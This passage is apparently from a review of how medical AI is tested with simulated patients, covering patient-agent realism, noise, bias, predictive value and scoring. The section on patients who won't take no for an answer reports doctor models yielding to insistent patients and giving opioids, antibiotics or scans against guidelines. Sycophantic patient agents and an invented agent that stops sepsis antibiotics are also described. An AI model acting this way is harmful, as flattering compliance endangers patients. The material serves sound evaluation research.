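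Preparation and style may not explain the whole difference between the audiologists and the AI. Both markers faulted the audiologists for failing to escalate appropriately in 17 consultations, but faulted the AI for this in only one. An independent team should repeat the comparison, since four of the seven authors list an affiliation with the company Orka Labs. A fairer comparison would let the audiologists practise with the AI patient and see the checklist, or would mark everyone on criteria that neither side had prepared for.

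In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), experienced physicians did better over video than Google's AI co-clinician, which can see and hear the patient. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios. Each actor repeated a scenario with the co-clinician, two other AI systems and one of three experienced physicians, in random order and with the same interface and time limit. On checklists written for each case, the experienced physicians earned 73.2% of the points for physical examination, compared with 51.5% for the co-clinician, and 86.7% for spotting warning signs, compared with 66.7%. They tied on deciding how urgently the patient needed care.

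Blinding was partial. The actors, who also did the scoring, knew when they were talking to a physician but not which AI they were talking to. The physicians knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI, which may have made them more careful. The co-clinician was furthest behind on some of the general ratings, including empathy, and knowing that the doctor is human could easily affect a rating of empathy. The case checklists are more trustworthy because they cover specific actions. When two actors played the same scenario, their total checklist scores put the doctors in nearly the same order, but their empathy ratings agreed less well.

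It is easier to hide who is human in text chat, which Google used to compare its earlier system, AMIE, with physicians. But text also removes the looks, sounds and movements that Shah and colleagues wanted to test. The audiology and video studies also differ in their patients, graders and medical fields, so their opposite results don't show that AI is better in writing and worse on video.

Conversely, an AI can take a human's place in a simulator made for people. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, in BodyInteract, a virtual hospital for training medical students and physicians. The AI used the same interface as a student and had to interpret screenshots and sounds as well as text. On four cases, it matched or exceeded the students at stabilizing the patient, but talked to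 the patient less than the students or an expert physician did.

Using an existing simulator gave Meincke and colleagues more than 14,000 student runs for comparison, many more than they could have collected in a new study. But students practising may try things just to see what happens, so their results may not show their best work. The study also had only one expert, and another emergency physician might have handled the four cases quite differently.

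### A human patient as a test of communication

A patient agent can reply only in ways that its model and instructions produce. Replacing it with a person tests whether the doctor agent can cope with real communication. In one of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, an actor playing a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the area around the navel, but the AI co-clinician wrongly placed the pain higher up. It also told an actor simulating symptoms of a muscle disease to "follow my finger", which the actor could not do because the AI has no finger. A written exchange with a patient agent probably would not have revealed either mistake.

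For a fair comparison, the doctor agent should get the same cases from a patient agent and from people, with the same instructions and limit on questions. The facts of each case must stay the same, but the people should choose their own words, because the researchers want to know how the wording affects the results. Several people should play each case, because one unusually talkative person could make a case look easy. Shah and colleagues had a second actor repeat half of their scenarios.

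It also matters who plays the role. Shah and colleagues used resident physicians because the actors had to produce convincing signs of disease, some of them only on request. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), which tests whether AI can refer outpatients to the right department, compared several patient agents with three physicians playing patients. GPT-4o behaved most like the physicians on all four measures, so the researchers chose it as their patient. But physicians know which symptoms matter and how to describe them, so GPT-4o may have been a more helpful patient than the members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues.

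If a clinic would tell its patients that the doctor is an AI, researchers should tell the participants playing patients too, since people may describe their symptoms differently to a machine. But if the study compares an AI with a human doctor, participants should know that they could have either one, but not which one they have.

### A clinician behind the machine

In a Wizard of Oz test, a person secretly operates what looks like an automatic system. In a simulated clinic, a clinician could play the record system and decide when test results arrive and what they show.

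A clinician who takes over the role of AgentClinic's measurement agent could return a believable abnormal blood count for the man with sepsis, where the simulated agent might report a normal one. The clinician could also report that the laboratory had lost the sample, or return a result that conflicts with the doctor agent's leading diagnosis to see whether the doctor agent repeats the test or ignores the result.

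Many simulated clinics also leave out delays. Meincke and colleagues point out that even two well-known interactive tests assume that the patient's condition stays the same, that results arrive at once, and that taking longer has no consequences. A doctor agent can therefore order every medical test it can think of without harming anyone. In a real emergency department, a patient with bleeding between the skull and the brain may need surgery before a heart scan could be finished.

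Software can now simulate delays too. *Asclepius* (2026) describes an agent tested in the Clinical Environment Simulator, which runs an emergency-department shift with several patients at once. Test results take time to arrive, and patients can get worse in the meantime. A model judge scores the agent partly on whether it acts in time. A human operator is therefore most useful for requests and complications that the programmers didn't foresee.

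The operator's freedom makes it harder to compare doctor agents fairly. If one agent waits ten minutes for a blood test and another waits an hour, the second may do worse because of the delay. Researchers should decide the delays and surprises in advance, and write rules for unexpected requests. The operator shouldn't know which doctor agent is being tested, and should record any departure from the rules.

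Studies outside medicine use similar precautions. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the same experimenter played the supposed AI for every team, using a disguised voice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), the operator played recorded messages in a fixed sequence. Fixed messages make sessions easier to compare, but an operator in a medical test needs enough freedom to answer an unexpected order.

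The operator can also play the AI assistant, to find out what patients would ask it. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 people having surgery for skin cancer. They practised dressing a mock wound on the face while a medically trained researcher operated a voice assistant that guided them through 14 steps and answered their questions. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 (41.9%) depended on the patient's situation. For example, one patient asked, "Is this the tape?", and a voice assistant could not work out what the patient was holding from medical knowledge or the instructions.

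Bali and colleagues then gave seven language models the questions and the conversation leading up to each one. Even with the full procedure and a clinical handout, the best model made an error on 39% of the questions. The full procedure reduced errors overall, but it made six of the seven models more likely to mention a later step before the patient had finished the current one. In a separate test of six current models, telling them to avoid the known errors helped but didn't eliminate the errors.

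Because all the models answered the same questions after the same conversations, differences between the patients can't explain differences between the models. But the patients never heard the models' answers, so it's unknown whether a patient would have corrected a wrong assumption at once or acted on it and put the dressing on badly.

An operator can also stand in for a robot that hasn't been programmed yet. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), two physician assistants controlled a robotic cart of emergency supplies during a training exercise. They used its lights or voice to guide participants to the items they needed, which let the researchers see how a good robot might behave.

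Participants in a Wizard of Oz test usually have to believe the system is automatic, or they may speak to it as they would to a person. The researchers should explain the deception afterwards, as researchers did in the study of AI conformity. When a clinician plays the record system for a doctor agent, no person is deceived, and the researchers can leave the clinician out of the agent's instructions. If human doctors take the same test for comparison, they should receive the same description of the record system and learn about the clinician afterwards.

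### A student in the doctor's seat

In *The diagnosis game* (2025), MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where Almansoori and colleagues work, suggests that medical students and physicians could practise diagnosis by playing the doctor in MedAgentSim. The AI patient's purpose is then to help the person learn, and the person's score in the simulator is only indirect evidence that it does. *MedSimAI* (2025), which describes another system for practising with AI patients, cites a study in which two months of such practice led to small improvements in OSCE results and less stress before the exam.

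A higher score in the simulator could mean that a student has learned to question patients, or only that they have got used to the software. A student who practised with a patient agent as talkative as AgentClinic's might learn to ask too few questions, and wouldn't find out until a real patient gave one-word answers.

Researchers could test whether practising with an AI patient works by randomly assigning students to an AI patient or a patient actor, with the same cases, hours and amount of feedback. Both groups would then take the same OSCE with new patient actors. The students should know when their patient is an AI, so that they don't assume real patients share its odd behaviour, but the examiners shouldn't know how each student practised.

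## How closely do simulated patients resemble real ones?

An overly talkative patient agent can mislead researchers as well as students. Researchers often call a patient agent "realistic" without separating three properties. An agent is faithful to the case file if it reports what the file contains without contradicting or adding to it. It behaves naturally if it talks, forgets and worries much as a person would. It has predictive value if doctor agents' scores with it predict how well they would do with real people.

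A simulated intensive care patient with a sudden rash is faithful to his file if he mentions his bowel operation when the doctor agent asks about it and doesn't invent a penicillin allergy. He behaves naturally if he complains of "spots" and is vague about when they appeared. Neither quality shows whether a doctor agent that diagnoses him correctly would do as well with real patients who have rashes.

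A patient agent can be faithful and natural and still be a poor predictor of how a doctor agent will perform with real patients, because prediction depends on how often things happen across many patients. Suppose one in three real patients forgets to mention a recent operation, while patient agents nearly always mention it. A clinician who reads a single transcript will find nothing wrong, since plenty of real patients do remember, but the doctor agent's average score will be too high. Even a stiff, robotic patient agent could be a good predictor if it left out the same facts as real patients.

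Researchers often check only fidelity and natural behaviour because these are easier to assess than predictive value. For *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain patients' care to them when they leave hospital, two emergency physicians talked to 48 AI patients and rated how well each one fitted its assigned personality, education, memory and medical situation. Measuring predictive value would also require real people in the patient's role.

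### The idealized patient

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes a common flaw in patient agents, including AgentClinic's. They simulate an "idealized patient" who gives an accurate, orderly and complete history as soon as the doctor asks. In the paper's example, the doctor correctly diagnoses a 45-year-old woman's heart attack in six turns when she is an idealized patient, but reaches the wrong diagnosis after 14 when she has trouble remembering and describing her symptoms.

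Real patients often give poor medical histories. In one study that Mansouri and colleagues cite, only 17.4% of older adults whose brain scans showed a stroke reported having had one, though some may never have noticed it. About 36% of American adults have limited health literacy, meaning they struggle to understand and use medical information. Patients also hide things they are ashamed of, such as heavy drinking.

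Language models unsurprisingly play idealized patients, since they have the whole case in front of them and their developers train them to be helpful. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, play both patient and doctor in four scenarios from a paediatric OSCE at the University of Leeds. Three paediatric consultants and three patient volunteers who help to run the OSCE read the conversations. The volunteers agreed that the patient agent seemed authentic in 10 of 12 judgments, but the consultants in only 6 of 12. Both groups thought it expressed emotion well.

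The assessors' comments explain some of the doubts. In one scenario, a teenage girl who had harmed herself told the doctor the whole story in reply to a single question, including the argument beforehand and her regret afterwards. The assessors found her over-eager and said she lacked the hesitation of a real patient. The consultants also noticed that the patient agents changed their minds too easily. That is a serious flaw in scenarios such as the one where the doctor has to address a mother's fear that a vaccine causes autism. Saggar and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. They didn't include human actors for comparison, and newer models may play these roles better.

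### Patients with personalities

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives each patient agent a persona as well as a case file, to try to make the patients less ideal. Six personalities (impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, talkative and neutral) are combined with three levels of language proficiency and two levels of memory for medical history to make 36 personas. The 37th is a highly confused patient, whose other traits stay fixed so that the confusion is easy to distinguish from, for example, poor language skills.

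The 170 case files come from emergency visits recorded in MIMIC-IV and cover five conditions that a doctor can tell apart by conversation alone: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, blocked bowel and stroke. Kyung and colleagues left out examinations and tests because hospital records contain too few results to answer every request. They also warn against reporting a normal result by default, as AgentClinic does.

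A model judge checked the patient agents' sentences against the file. With Llama 3.3 70B, the model Kyung and colleagues chose for the simulator, 98.1% of statements about something in the file agreed with it. But about 39% of sentences contained at least one detail that wasn't in the file. Kyung and colleagues allow this improvisation because a patient who keeps answering "I don't know" holds up the conversation. Four clinicians rated the improvised details 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility. But a plausible detail can still change the case, like the new medicines that the man with the rash mentioned in the invented AgentClinic encounter.

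The same clinicians also had 108 conversations with the simulated patients, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Their ratings averaged 3.89 out of 4 over six criteria, including whether the patient communicated as they would expect a real emergency patient to. The clinicians knew each patient's assigned persona, which probably made it easier to recognize. Impatient and distrustful patients may challenge a doctor's communication skills the most, but most of the eight models that Kyung and colleagues tried had difficulty playing them, perhaps because safety training discourages hostile language.

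### Patients who forget, ramble and hide things

Kyung and colleagues studied the patient agents rather than how much a difficult patient lowers a doctor agent's score. Mansouri and colleagues measured that loss with VeriSim, which adds six kinds of "noise" to a patient's communication:

- poor memory, such as confusion about when symptoms began
- limited health literacy, such as saying "sugar" for diabetes
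- strong emotion, such as panic about a heart attack
- a rambling style
- reluctance to admit stigmatized behaviour
- fixed beliefs, such as a diagnosis the patient found online

Each kind has five levels of severity, from none to extreme.

A language model told to play a confused patient may invent symptoms, so VeriSim checks every reply before the doctor agent sees it. It splits the reply into single medical claims, looks up each one in a database of medical terms, and compares it with the patient's record. If the record lists chest pain and a blood pressure drug, the patient may say "my chest feels heavy", but a claim to be taking a diabetes pill fails the check, and the patient agent has to write a new reply. The checks cut the rate of invented symptoms from 24.2% to 6.7%, while the average realism rating fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. A physician and a nurse rated 300 of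 the conversations, and their ratings agreed closely.

Seven doctor agents questioned 300 patients, some from emergency records and some from an artificial set of cases. In the noisy version, each patient had two kinds of noise at intermediate levels. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters:

| Doctor agent | Accuracy, idealized patients | Accuracy, noisy patients | Increase in conversation length |
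|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55.1% |

Every model lost between 15 and 25 percentage points, including OpenBioLLM, Meditron and BioMistral, which had medical training. The small models lost the most. In 43.6% of the failures that Mansouri and colleagues analysed, a patient's digression misled the doctor agent. For example, it might look for a tropical infection because a patient with pneumonia talked about a family trip. In another 38.2%, the doctor agent failed to clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems". In the rest, it settled on a diagnosis too soon.

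Testing with idealized patients overstated how good the models were in this experiment, but the seven models rank in the same order in both columns. Such testing might not mislead someone choosing between two models, but it would mislead someone deciding whether either is good enough for patients.

Mansouri and colleagues call the loss a "Sim-to-Real gap", but both groups of patients were simulated. The size of the loss depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add. With one kind of noise instead of two, accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, because a good doctor could also get the answer wrong when a patient conceals a key symptom. Having physicians question the same noisy patients would show how much of the loss better questioning could recover. All seven doctor agents are older models, and current ones may cope better with a rambling patient.

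### Comparisons with human actors

*Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI patient, EasyMED, with patient actors. Two training books supplied physicians' questions and actors' answers from 58 cases, and EasyMED answered the same questions. GPT-4o scored both sets of answers on eight criteria, giving the actors 97.33 out of 100 and EasyMED 96.98. On a sample of 30, GPT-4o's scores correlated fairly well with those of two clinical experts.

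The near tie shows that EasyMED resembles a good patient actor, who may not resemble a typical patient. Scores were higher for complete answers, a coherent story, patience and cooperation, so a real patient who forgot dates, lost patience and contradicted herself would have scored badly. The questions were also fixed, so an odd answer from EasyMED could not mislead the physician into asking the wrong follow-up questions.

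Zhang and colleagues then tested whether practice with an AI patient works, using an experiment much like the one suggested above. Fourteen medical students practised for two weeks with EasyMED and two weeks with patient actors, half starting with each. Two examiners who didn't know the students' groups marked an OSCE before, between and after the two periods. In the first two weeks, students improved by 15.5 points with EasyMED and 12.2 with actors. With seven students in each group, that 3.3-point difference has a standard error of about four points, so it could easily be due to chance. EasyMED sessions also lasted nearly twice as long, partly because students had to type.

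Even so, both groups improved a lot, and a session cost about $0.73 with EasyMED and $53 with an actor. Because students go on to meet real patients under supervision, a patient agent may be good enough for them to practice with even if it isn't realistic enough to test a doctor agent.

*Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes AIPatient, a simulated patient that looks up facts in a database built from hospital records before it answers. It answered 94.15% of factual questions correctly, compared with 68.94% for a version without the database and the agents that search it. Twenty medical students then judged AIPatient against human volunteers by questioning both about the same cases in a text chat, without being told which was which. The volunteers had no medical background but had trained for the role.

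The students rated AIPatient's emotions as more believable than the volunteers' (4.37 versus 3.74 out of 5). They also gave it somewhat higher ratings for following the script and fitting the medical condition, though chance could explain those differences. In interviews, some students complained that AIPatient was wordy and handled unusual questions poorly.

Yu and colleagues found that AIPatient expressed emotion more believably than human volunteers, but the volunteers were not professional actors and had to convey pain or fear by typing, without a face or a voice. The study therefore shows only that students found AIPatient convincing in a chat window. That is useful for teaching, but a rating of believability depends on what the rater expects a patient to sound like. The same limitation applies to the 6.7 out of 10 that clinicians gave AgentClinic's patient agent.

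In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and Muttreja, 2026), people who tried to identify replies written by GPT-4o did worse than chance, which means they took them for human more often than not. Yet an analysis of more than 2,000 turns of conversation found that GPT-4o's patients were more formal and more uniform in their choice of words, while the humans varied more in emotion. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared several newer models with human actors in respiratory cases. It also found differences in style, including more negative emotion from the AI patients, although the medical content was similar. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression, designed for training counsellors, differ from human ones in ways that earlier tests had missed. Such differences can be clear when measured over many conversations even if people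 overlook them in a single one.

### Stereotypes

Bias in a patient agent is another flaw that may show up only across many conversations. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a September 2026 preprint about an audit of AI patients in one scenario, a consultation about medicine that prevents HIV infection. The researchers varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations and ran 20 conversations for each, 4,320 in total.

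Anal sex came up in 100% of cases with gay men, 83% of those with bisexual men and 3% of those with heterosexual men. Together, the six factors explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk. Some difference between groups would be realistic, but real gay men don't all have the same sexual history. A student who practises with these patients may learn to infer risk from a man's identity instead of asking what he does. A doctor agent that made the same inference would usually be right in the simulation but would miss heterosexual men who need the medicine.

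Schmidgall and colleagues wrote the biases they studied in AgentClinic into their instructions, whereas these biases came from the model's own assumptions. They entered both when the model wrote the case and when it played the patient. According to Yesil, the model wrote women as heavier drinkers but played them as lighter ones, so the two biases cancelled out in the finished conversations. An audit of the conversations alone would have missed both. A simulator that uses existing cases, as AgentClinic does, avoids bias from writing the case but not from playing the patient. Yesil's audit covered only one medical scenario, and no one has yet shown that the same pattern appears in others, such as chest pain.

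### Do the scores predict results with people?

To test whether a patient agent has predictive value, researchers need results from people and simulated patients on the same cases with the same AI. Bean and colleagues collected both in their study of the British public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that someone in each situation should consider.

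The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a response on the scale and named the conditions they had considered. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

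Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated users:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of response.

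The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full scenario, because people often left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described almost the same headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that it came on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

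More was lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the person's answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions people then named, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. AgentClinic would not measure this loss because it scores only the doctor agent's diagnosis.

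For the simulated version, GPT-4o played the participant. Its instructions, adapted from those of Johri and colleagues, were to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o talked to each of the three chatbots ten times about each scenario, 300 conversations in all, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

The simulated users reproduced part of the problem. They scored 34 points lower than the models alone at naming a relevant condition, while people scored at least 60 points lower. The simulated users did no worse than the models alone at choosing a response, so a test with them would not have shown the loss seen with people.

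Simulated scores could be too high and still show which scenarios are hard for people. Bean and colleagues tested this by comparing simulated and human scores in each scenario. The slope of the line relating them would be 1 if human scores rose as much as simulated scores did, and 0 if simulated scores did not help predict human ones.

| Chatbot | Slope, relevant condition | Slope, right response |
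|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

Simulated scores did not predict human scores for naming conditions. Each chatbot had only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest relationship, but none comes close to 1.

The simulated users may have been a better guide for choosing a response than the slopes suggest. They were right either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, while human scores were less extreme. A line relating all-or-nothing scores to moderate ones will be fairly flat even if both agree on which scenarios are hard. With GPT-4o, a slope of 0.33 means that people scored roughly 33 points higher on the scenarios that simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. The relationship was weaker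 with Command R+ and could be due to chance.

The all-or-nothing results also show that the simulation lacked variety. Ten conversations with the same simulated user were nearly identical, while real people approached the chatbots in very different ways. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. One trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right. Running the simulation a thousand times instead of ten would make its average more precise but would not add these kinds of behavior.

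These results may not apply to every simulated patient. The participants only read about their symptoms, whereas a real patient with a terrible headache doesn't have to remember from a page that it came on suddenly. Real patients may also be more frightened, which could make them better or worse sources of information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether people using them would too. They added the simulated users after registering their plan for the human study, so the comparison between simulated and human users deserves a little more caution than the main result.

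Most importantly, the study tested only one patient agent with one simple set of instructions, without personas like PatientSim's or noise like VeriSim's. Simulated patients that forget and ramble would probably bring the average score closer to the human one, but so would any handicap of the right size. A better test is whether they fail on the same scenarios as people, and for the same reasons. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and the human conversations, so other researchers could run this test without recruiting participants. They could adjust the noise on five scenarios until the simulated scores match the human ones, then check whether the same settings predict the human results on the other five.

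## How are encounters scored, and can the scores be trusted?

A realistic patient is of little use if researchers score the encounter badly. They usually score one or more of four things: the doctor agent's final diagnosis, the information it gathered, its manner in conversation, and the safety of its actions.

### One encounter, four scores

In another invented encounter, the man in intensive care tells the doctor agent about his sudden rash. The agent says it is sorry he has this so soon after an operation. It asks when the rash began and whether it itches, then requests a skin examination, which reveals the tightly wrapped blankets and fragile blisters. It explains in plain words that his sweat ducts are blocked, that the rash is harmless, and that he needs fewer blankets. When he mentions that the nurses have given him several new medicines, it orders all of them stopped as a precaution,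 including the antibiotics for his sepsis.

| What is scored | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Correct | It matches the reference diagnosis |
| Information | 3 of 10 checklist items | The agent never asked about fever, allergies or the names of the medicines |
| Manner | 5 out of 5 | It was kind and easy to understand |
| Safety | Fail | It stopped the treatment for a life-threatening infection |

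This encounter would raise the agent's accuracy in AgentClinic, because accuracy there depends only on the diagnosis. Averaging the four results wouldn't help much, since a good score for manners would partly offset a bad score for an order that could kill the patient.

Diagnosis is the easiest of the four to score because it can be compared with a reference. Safety is harder to score because experts can disagree about which treatment was right, as they have over the medication score of an agent called MIRA, and because a safe agent must also escalate at the right moment.

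### Scoring with a checklist

To score information gathering, researchers need a list of what a competent doctor would ask. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides such lists for 5,200 invented patients, with more than 60,000 items in total. A language model drafted the items for each case from medical guidelines, and other models rejected or improved weak ones. Each item then stayed only if at least two of three experts voted to keep it.

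Each item has a weight that reflects its importance. After the encounter, a model judge marks each item as satisfied or not, and the score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. Suppose the items for a patient with a cough are asking about fever (weight 3), smoking (2) and recent travel (1). A doctor agent that asks about fever and travel but not smoking scores 4 out of 6, or 67%.

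Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2025, with a limit of 12 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, covering about 52% of the checklist by the ninth or tenth turn. GPT-5 had covered less than 30% after four turns but was still improving at the end. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B at 30% to 35%.

They conclude that even advanced models miss nearly half of what experts consider critical. That may be too harsh. The cases have about 12 items each, so a doctor agent that asked one question per turn would have to cover a new item with every question to get full marks. No physicians took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The checklist also measures only whether the agent asked, so an agent could ask every question on it and still get the diagnosis wrong.

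### Comparing written and conversational answers

*AutoMedic*, which found that every model did worse in conversation than on written questions, also scores several aspects of the encounter. GPT-4o turns each exam question into a patient profile and plays both the patient and the clinical staff. The doctor agent starts with only the patient's age and sex. After at most 20 turns, it receives the exam question and answer options without the case description. The model playing the doctor also answers the full written question.

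Models that did well on the written questions tended to do well in conversation, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was weaker, at 0.63, among models with extra medical training, most of which did worse than general models. Some of the largest drops in score had little to do with medicine. DeepSeek-R1-70B sometimes ended the conversation at the wrong moment, and Med42-v2-70B answered its own questions without waiting for the patient.

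The accuracy score is a model's conversational accuracy multiplied by the ratio of its conversational to its written accuracy. A model with 80% written accuracy and 60% conversational accuracy scores 0.60 × 0.60/0.80 = 0.45, while a model with 60% accuracy in both formats scores 0.60. The formula helps identify models that are much less accurate in conversation than in writing, but it isn't useful for choosing a doctor agent, because both models diagnose the same share of patients correctly in conversation.

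The other three scores are also easy to misread:

- Efficiency rewards correct answers reached with few words per turn. A model that halved its words would double its score, even if it cut only words of comfort.
- Empathy is a rating from the patient agent, which may not like the same things as a real patient.
- Robustness is the share of conversations without certain breakdowns, such as the doctor agent playing the other roles itself. It doesn't measure whether the agent can handle a difficult patient.

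Scoring accuracy, efficiency and empathy separately shows differences between models that accuracy alone would miss. gpt-oss-120B had the best average accuracy but did poorly on efficiency and empathy. In one conversation, it gave a patient with severe stomach pain a numbered list of at least 11 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as accurate and had the highest empathy scores.

Four medical professionals checked the scores by rating 30 conversations, 15 each from Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3-70B. They ranked the two models the same way as the automatic scores did on all four measures. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only two models, random rankings would match on all four measures one time in 16.

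### Patients who won't take no for an answer

None of these scores directly tests whether a doctor agent will do something it knows to be wrong because a patient insists. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated emergency care. Its patient agents ask for one of three things that guidelines advise against: opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a typical migraine. The doctor agent's instructions tell it to be empathetic and include the relevant guideline, so giving in can't be explained by not having been told the guideline.

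Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the patient, using one of five tactics: expressing fear ("What if it's a brain tumor?"), telling stories about friends or other doctors, challenging the doctor's judgment, acting as if the matter were already settled, or citing supposed research. The patient acknowledges refusals but never accepts them, and the conversation always lasts ten exchanges. Peng and colleagues ran each combination of request and tactic five times, for a total of 75 encounters per doctor model and 1,425 across all 19.

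Three model judges (GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then labeled each conversation by whether the doctor agent gave in, refused appropriately, refused badly (for example, dismissively), or avoided the request. The program used the majority label, or recorded avoidance if all three labels differed.

The doctor models gave in about 36% of the time overall, but they differed enormously:

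| Share of encounters in which the model gave in | Doctor models |
|---|---|
| 0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-3 Mini |
| 1.3% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok-4, Grok-4 Fast |
| 8% to 17% | Kimi K2 (8.0%), GPT-4.1 Nano (9.3%), GPT-5 (17.3%) |
| 31% to 47% | GPT-5 Nano (30.7%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (36.0%), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini (46.7% each) |
| 52% to 64% | GLM-4.5-Air (52.0%), DeepSeek-V3.1 (53.3%), GPT-3.5 Turbo (64.0%) |
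| 88% to 100% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick (88.0% each), Mistral Medium 3.1 (100%) |

Newer models were not consistently better. For example, GPT-5 Mini gave in five times as often as GPT-4.1 Nano, though Peng and colleagues didn't formally test whether a model's age or size had an effect. They ran the test in October 2025, so current models may behave differently.

How often models gave in also depended on the request, with rates of 44.0% for a CT scan, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Peng and colleagues suggest that the dangers of opioids are more vivid than those of an unnecessary scan, but three scenarios can't show whether this is the reason. The patient's tactic made little difference, with rates between 35.1% and 39.3%. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between tactics, so smaller ones may exist.

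Doctors also order unnecessary scans for insistent patients, but none took this test. It therefore shows which models resist pressure better than others, but not whether any of them resists it better than a physician. *MedPRESS* (2026), a newer test of how models respond to pressure from patients, notes that people often ask models for health advice with no clinician supervising, so no one would catch the mistake.

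### How well do judges and clinicians agree?

Two clinicians checked 95 of these conversations without seeing the judges' labels. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading.

Suppose a clinician and a model judge each read 100 conversations, and each decides that the doctor agent gave in 10 times:

| | Clinician: gave in | Clinician: refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: gave in** | 5 | 5 |
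| **Judge: refused** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 conversations, which sounds good. But a judge that labelled every conversation "refused" without reading it would also agree with the clinician 90 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two assigned their labels at random but kept the same totals, they would agree on "gave in" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and on "refused" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that didn't read anything would get.

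Peng and colleagues report that their panel of judges agreed with each of two clinicians, on whether the doctor agent gave in, at least as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.957 between the panel and one clinician, 0.936 between the panel and the other, and 0.936 between the two clinicians. Of the 95 conversations, the panel disagreed with one clinician on two and with the other on three, and the clinicians disagreed with each other on three.

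The panel did worse on the other labels. One clinician found that the doctor agent avoided the request in five conversations and the other found ten, while the panel found none. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged seven, but the other two judges outvoted it each time. The panel also counted more appropriate refusals than either clinician did. So the rates of giving in are trustworthy, but some of the models that seem to refuse well may only be avoiding the request.

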